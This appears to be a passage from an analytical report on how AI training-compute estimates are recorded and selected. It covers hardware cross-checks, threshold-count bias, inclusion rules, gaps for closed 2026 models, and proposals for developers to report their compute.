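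### Chips, training time and chip speed

A separate check is whether the hardware could have produced the recorded growth. Multiplying the growth rates of chip numbers, training time, peak speed and utilization should give the growth rate of compute. Epoch AI fitted trends to the first three for 63 frontier models released since 2018, excluding models fine-tuned from existing ones.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
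|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Product, for models with all three | 4.27 times | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The first three rates multiply to only 3.6 because each column is missing values for different models. Using only the models with all three values gives 4.27, close to the 4.17 for recorded compute.

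The agreement is reassuring but imprecise, since the 90% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from −0.4 to 0.7. If the true difference were 0.7, with the product growing 4.9 times a year and recorded compute 4.2 times, the gap between them would widen about threefold over seven years. The check could therefore miss an error larger than the one in the example above, where growth of 5.0 times a year appeared as 5.7.

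Unless the compute figures are exactly right, any difference between the two rates combines the change in utilization with the change in the errors. Epoch AI left utilization out because it had too few values for it.

How much the comparison proves depends on where each compute figure came from:

- **Hardware-based estimates.** The recorded compute comes from the same hardware data, so the two trends would agree even if the chip count were wrong.
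- **Operation counts.** Here the hardware data is a real check, especially if the developer measured the chip-hours and didn't calculate them from the amount of data.
- **Averages of the two methods.** Half of the logarithm of the recorded figure comes from the hardware, so an error in the hardware data partly carries over.

For many closed models, the chip count and training time also come from the same leak or company statement as the compute figure.

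Estimates of peak speed and hardware-based estimates of compute share a weakness because Epoch AI uses the same rules for both when the number format is unknown. It assumes 16-bit training on chips whose matrix units support it. For other chips, it assumes ordinary 16-bit training if the hardware benefits from it and the model came out after June 22, 2017, and 32-bit training otherwise. Under these rules, it never assumes 8-bit training. If developers have been switching to 8-bit numbers without announcing it, the peak speeds and the hardware-based compute figures are too low by the same factor, and the two trends still agree.

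A stricter test would use only models with an operation count and separately reported chip-hours. Far fewer models would qualify, and most would be open, so we would learn little about the closed models with the least reliable figures.

The estimated growth rates for the separate quantities are fairly stable. Epoch AI got similar results when it defined the frontier as the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in peak speed from a factor of 1.4 a year to 1.6. In a different analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

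Training time can't keep growing forever, because a developer who starts a run later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027, give or take about two years. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in language models' training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6. If recorded compute still grew at the old rate, the cause might be, for example, faster growth in clusters or a growing error in the estimates.

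### Counting models above a threshold

Estimation errors affect counts differently from growth rates. Regulators and forecasters often want to know how many models exceed a fixed level of compute, and estimates that are right on average can still distort that count.

Random errors in compute estimates tend to inflate the number of models counted above a threshold, because there are usually more models just below it than just above it. Suppose 30 models are slightly below and 10 slightly above, and errors put a fifth of each group on the wrong side. Six models move up and two move down, so the database shows 14 models above the threshold instead of 10.

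Astronomers call this Eddington bias, which Arthur Eddington described in 1913. When they count radio sources above a given brightness, noise lifts more faint sources over the limit than it pushes bright ones below it. *Interplanetary Scintillation studies with the Murchison Wide-field Array III* (2018) corrects for the effect with 10,000 simulated surveys, adding noise to an assumed distribution of brightness and comparing the resulting counts with the true ones. A compute tracker could use the same method.

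The size of the bias depends on how steeply the count falls as the threshold rises. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast based on Epoch AI's data, gives 54 models above 10²³ FLOP for 2023, 19 above 10²⁴ and 4 above 10²⁵. The count therefore falls by a factor of 3.7 on average for each tenfold increase in compute, and by 4.75 over the last step. If it falls at a constant rate and the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, the ratio of the recorded to the true count is:

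e^(k²τ²/2)

Here k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the count falls, and τ is again the standard deviation of the errors, in orders of magnitude.

| Confidence level of all records | Count too high by, if it falls 3.7 times | Count too high by, if it falls 4.75 times |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7% | 11% |
| Likely | 37% | 57% |
| Speculative | 101% | 171% |

The bias is small for well-documented models, but it could be serious for a list made up mostly of guesses. If the share of guesses rises over time, the number of models above the threshold will appear to grow faster than it really does.

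If every estimate is too high or too low by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same, but the number of models above a given compute threshold changes. For example, if that number falls by a factor of 3.7 with each tenfold increase in the threshold, doubling every estimate would make the count 48% too high. The Epoch AI list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has six entries between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, including Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra. If all its estimates were 25% too high, these six models would not belong on the list.

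The bias may not run in the same direction as in the astronomers' example, where noise scatters measurements around the true values. If a tracker fills gaps with typical values, the true values scatter around the recorded ones instead. Because more records lie just below the threshold than just above it, more would be wrongly placed below it than above it, and the recorded count above the threshold would be too low.

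Epoch AI places 33 models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, 25 of which have a compute estimate. If the list's three labels correspond to the database's confidence levels, the confidence interval for each estimate gives a rough probability that the model is above the threshold. These probabilities add up to 19, so about six of the 25 models would actually be below it. If each of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out had a 27% chance of being above the threshold, the expected number above it would offset those six. The total of 33 could therefore be about right even if the list included several models that are below the threshold.

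This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty in individual entries. It gives Llama 3.1-405B a 2% chance of being below the threshold, although Meta's published figures make that practically impossible. But summing the probabilities estimates the total better than counting the entries above the threshold, because it gives a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ less weight than one at 3.5 × 10²⁶.

Forecasts of future counts add other uncertainties, most of them larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection starts with the largest training run expected each year, then spreads the other models below it according to the residuals of a trend line fitted to models from 2010 to 2024.

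Those residuals include estimation errors, so the assumed spread is probably somewhat too wide. Overestimating the largest past model would also make every other model look smaller relative to it. The projection's 80% intervals cover hardware prices, training duration and the distribution of compute, but not errors in the recorded figures. Epoch AI projects 61 models for 2030 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one, a far wider range than random errors are likely to cause. Such errors should also matter less by then, because 10²⁶ FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model, and errors would push roughly as many models above that threshold as below it.

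## Missing models and inclusion rules

The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models an analyst includes in the fit. A model is included only if Epoch AI has entered it in its database, someone can estimate its training compute, and it meets the analyst's selection rule. In late November 2026, the database contained 3,731 models, of which 1,429 had compute estimates. Epoch AI's current trend for notable models uses 428.

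### Entering the database and becoming notable

Epoch AI first applies a loose filter. It requires reliable documentation that a model exists and matters to machine learning, and the model must have a component that learns and have actually been trained. In 2024, Epoch AI also required an entry in every mandatory field, which could keep out poorly documented models.

Coverage is uneven. Of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026, two thirds were language or vision models from 2018 or later. Only 215 were from before 2010, and Epoch AI found those mostly in textbooks and reviews, which tend to mention successes. Epoch AI adds the most prominent new releases within days but can take months to add others. Prominent models, which are often large, are therefore overrepresented in the newest months, which can make the recent end of a trend too high.

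About 30% of the models in the database, 1,128, are notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
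- comparable importance, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Epoch AI's citation threshold for inclusion is 5,000 in its documentation but still 1,000 in its FAQ. Either threshold favours older models, which have had more time to collect citations.

The cost criterion has a more direct effect on trends because it selects models that used a lot of compute. If Grok 4 is the most expensive model so far, at Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million, a new model now has to cost $4.9 million to qualify this way. Hardly any model from the early 2010s cost $1 million, so the rule mainly adds large recent models, which makes the trend steeper. Epoch AI's 2024 definition had no cost criterion. Adding one may partly explain why the estimated growth rate for notable models rose from 4.1 times a year in 2024 to 4.7 on the current page.

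### Large-scale and frontier models

Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use. The database marks 521 models that exceed or may exceed this threshold. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI kept a separate table for models whose compute was plausible but unconfirmed, and that Epoch AI may still have missed some models from secretive developers.

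A fixed compute threshold is useful for counting models but unsuitable for measuring growth in training compute. Only exceptional models exceed 10²³ FLOP in the early years, but many ordinary ones do later. A line fitted to the models above the threshold starts too high and is therefore too flat.

The compute needed to qualify as a frontier model rises over time, and Epoch AI defines the threshold in two ways. Its guide to the columns defines a frontier model as one in the top 5 by training compute at its release, and 138 models are marked as such. The documentation overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top 10. Epoch AI noted in its changelog that it "clarified" the criterion in May 2025, but did not give the old or new wording. Anyone who reports a count of frontier models should therefore state which definition they used.

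Under either definition, a new model has to use more compute than the fifth- or tenth-largest model so far, so the threshold can never fall. If developers released only models below the threshold for a year, the frontier trend would have no points for that year instead of showing a decline. Even the most capable model of 2026 wouldn't count as a frontier model if it were trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

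### How selection changes the growth rate

Epoch AI's 2024 update gives growth rates for several ways of selecting models from the same database. The rates cover 2010 to May 2024, except where the table lists a later start.

| Models selected | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 at release | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Epoch AI's earlier definition of the frontier | 3.7 times | 3.4 to 4.0 |
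| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| OpenAI's top models since August 2017 | 5.3 times | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | 10.9 times | 4.0 to 62.6 |

The first two rows both describe "frontier" models, but their growth rates, compounded over ten years, give totals that differ by a factor of 36. The earlier 2022 definition selected models whose log compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean of a two-year window. If log compute is normally distributed, this selects the top 22% of models in each window.

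That cutoff moves whenever the tracker adds small models. Suppose a window has 100 models with a mean of 10²² FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The cutoff is then 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the tracker adds 50 models with a mean of 10²⁰ FLOP and the same spread, the cutoff falls by about two thirds, to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, even though the frontier hasn't changed. A top-10 rule would give the same result before and after. Epoch AI tripled its number of compute estimates between the two analyses and prefers the new rule partly because low-compute models affect it less.

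The number of models in the top group matters much less. The growth rate is between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for every choice from the top 5 to the top 20, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The inconsistency between Epoch AI's pages about the top 5 and top 10 therefore hardly affects the trend.

Selecting by type of model can affect the estimated growth rate more. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year because these models started small and caught up with the largest AI models around 2020. Since then, training compute for the ten largest language models has grown by a factor of about 5.0 a year. The estimate for OpenAI's flagship models is the least reliable because it is based on five models.

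The order of the filters can also change the sample. In its comparison of China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI first took the ten largest models at any time in each region and then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. Reversing the steps would add some language models that missed the top ten because game-playing or vision systems were larger.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

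Epoch AI excluded these two Go programs from its estimate of recent frontier growth because of the compute they used for self-play. They used so much more compute than other 2017 models that removing them reduces the mean squared error of a single straight-line fit by 28%.

Besides the line that bends once, Epoch AI fitted one that can jump to a new level where its slope changes.

| Shape of the trend | Recent growth with both programs | Recent growth without them |
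|---|---|---|
| One bend | 3.33 times a year | 4.17 times a year |
| A jump and a new slope | 4.35 times a year | 4.82 times a year |

Epoch AI chose between the shapes using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The jump scores better when the data include the programs, and the simple bend scores slightly better when they don't. Using the better-scoring shape each time gives almost the same recent growth rate, 4.35 with the programs and 4.17 without them. Much of the often-quoted gap between 3.3 and 4.2 comes from fitting a line without a jump to data that include the programs, so the gap overstates how much the recent growth rate depends on these two outliers.

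The exclusion may also become harder to apply. Developers of reasoning models now spend a growing share of compute on generating the model's own attempts at tasks, which is similar to self-play. Excluding every model trained this way would eventually remove most frontier models. A more consistent rule would count data-generation compute either for every model or for none.

### Why the largest estimates tend to be too high

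When analysts choose the models with the largest recorded figures, they favor models whose compute was overestimated as well as models that used more compute. This happens even if the errors cancel on average on a log scale, as they do when two of six estimates are twice the true value, two are half of it and two are correct.

| Model | True compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Recorded compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
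| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 10 |
| E | 4 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3 |

The recorded top three are C, D and B. They include both overestimated models but not A, which actually used the most compute. Their recorded compute has a geometric mean of 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but they actually used 5.9 × 10²⁵ on average. The true top three, A, B and C, average 7.0 × 10²⁵, so the recorded frontier is 36% too high.

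If both the errors and the models' true distances from the trend follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, the expected overestimate is:

(error variance ÷ total variance) × recorded distance above the trend

For notable models, the total variance is about 3.27. The figure for a model recorded at 100 times the trend is too high by an average factor of 1.13 if the errors in the database are as large as the Confident label implies, 1.7 if they are as large as Likely implies, and 3.2 if they are as large as Speculative implies.

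If the evidence about the largest models gets worse each year, this overestimate grows and makes the trend look steeper than it is. If the overestimate rose from zero to 36% over five years, true growth of 5.0 times a year would look like 5.3. Overestimating one model also raises the compute that later models need to count as frontier models, so when Epoch AI revises a figure, it should recheck which later models qualify.

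### What is missing in 2026

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that Our World in Data's chart of notable models leaves out half of them because nobody has estimated their compute. Most of the missing models are frontier models in the ordinary sense. Developers have not published a figure for any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate.

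*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) adds that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. That error range applies to estimates at the Speculative level, and many estimates for open models are far more accurate. Missing values are the more serious problem for anyone studying the past year.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

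McCandlish didn't specify which models he meant, so a tracker can't enter the 10²⁶ FLOP limit for any particular one. But if most of them are below that limit, an analyst could use it as an upper bound on their median.

The statement can also be used to check outsiders' guesses. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had expected that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an 8-bit format to train its Opus 4 models. He now thinks that some Opus models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make his guess at least three times too high for those models. He also had to guess whether Anthropic had used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

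Spending is a poor substitute for missing training compute figures. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If training compute had also quadrupled in a year, starting from Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than a sixth of that, though "most" may include small models that were never meant to match Opus.

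### What the gaps do to a trend

Suppose a tracker has figures for ten leading models in each of five years, compute grew by a factor of 5 each year, and each model from the fifth year took 10²⁶ FLOP. In the sixth year, developers release ten more leading models and publish nothing about them. The estimated growth rate over the six years depends on what the analyst assumes about those ten models.

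| Assumption about the sixth year | Compute per model | Estimated yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the trend | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.5 times |
| On the trend | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.0 times |
| The same as the year before | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.0 times |
| Half as much as the year before | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 times |

Leaving out the missing models also gives 5.0, the same result as assuming they are on the trend. An analyst who drops them is therefore making an assumption about them, even if unintentionally. The confidence interval does not account for the chance that this assumption is wrong. In this example, the interval would have zero width because the known models all lie exactly on the line.

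The trend can be wrong even when some models from every year have a compute figure. Suppose developers release five closed and five open models each year. The closed ones always take ten times as much compute as the open ones, and compute for both kinds grows 5 times a year. For the first three years the tracker has compute figures for all ten models, but for the next three it has them only for the open ones. Because the closed developers stopped publishing their figures, a line fitted to all the known models gives growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.

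An analyst can correct for this by fitting parallel lines to the two groups, which recovers the 5.0. But that works only if both groups kept growing at the same rate, and the analyst can't check that because the tracker has no data on the closed models after the third year. Real data have the same weakness, since an analyst can't tell from the open models of 2026 whether closed developers sped up or slowed down.

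Missing compute figures also affect which models are marked as frontier. If the three largest models have no figure, the database's top 5 consists of the fourth- to eighth-largest, and nothing in the column shows that larger models exist.

### Proposals for reporting

Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, the *Communications of the ACM* opinion article *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to publish their training compute. No award-winning paper at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated its training compute unambiguously. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report their compute but usually accepted a description of the hardware and training setup.

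The article recommends reporting the FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format. It acknowledges that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. It also proposes that software libraries such as PyTorch include a tool that measures compute automatically. This would save researchers work, but developers with commercial reasons for secrecy could still withhold the result.

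The article doesn't accept training time and hardware as a substitute for FLOP. This is right because utilization varies so much, but chip-hours are still worth publishing alongside the FLOP total so that outsiders can check it.

In their 2026 proposal, Bachler and his co-authors argue that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. They want to know how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods, because shortages of chips and electricity could slow growth in compute but not improvements in methods. Ritchie adds that companies already need the number for regulators and could publish it the same day.

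Competition is the usual reason for secrecy. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important to stay silent about, though his statement gave only an upper limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how the company allocates its compute. That would help estimate the share used for final training runs, but a company-wide allocation doesn't supply the missing figures for individual models.

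A rounded compute figure would reveal less to competitors and still be very useful. If a developer rounded its compute to the nearest power of two, the figure would be off by at most a factor of 1.4, well within the margin of error for a Confident record.

### Would companies count the same way?

Kevin Lacker objected in a comment on Ritchie's article that companies would report FLOP in different ways, so the numbers wouldn't be consistent. He added that a FLOP on an old A100 chip isn't worth the same as one on Nvidia's newest systems.

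Inconsistent counting is a minor problem for pre-training. Whether a company includes attention usually changes the total by about a tenth, and excluding inconsistently counted figures would leave many models with no figure at all. Inconsistent counting matters much more for reinforcement learning, where the two ways of counting AlphaGo Zero's compute differ by a factor of about 500. A single number without an explanation could therefore mislead people about the models that interest them most.

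A developer could solve most of this with a few lines of text. At a minimum, it would have to state:

- which version of the model the figure covers
- the FLOP for pre-training and for post-training, as separate numbers
- how much of the post-training compute went into generating attempts
- whether the total includes a base model, a teacher model or the generation of synthetic data
- whether it counts only the operations that training requires or everything the chips executed, including repeated calculations
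- the number format, the type of chip and the chip-hours.

Suppose a developer reports 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, of which 2.5 × 10²⁵ went into generating attempts. A database that counts everything would list 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that counts only updates to the model would list 6.5 × 10²⁵. If developers reported this breakdown, they wouldn't have to agree on a definition of training compute, because readers could calculate the total under whichever definition they need.

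The chip details answer Lacker's other point. A newer chip performs operations faster and more cheaply, which affects the cost and energy use of training but not the number of operations it took.

Developers should also publish figures for models they have already released. In the example with open and closed models, suppose the closed developers published nothing for three years and a law then made them report every new model. The line through the known models would show training compute growing 6.7 times a year instead of 5.0, and this apparent acceleration would be due to the law.
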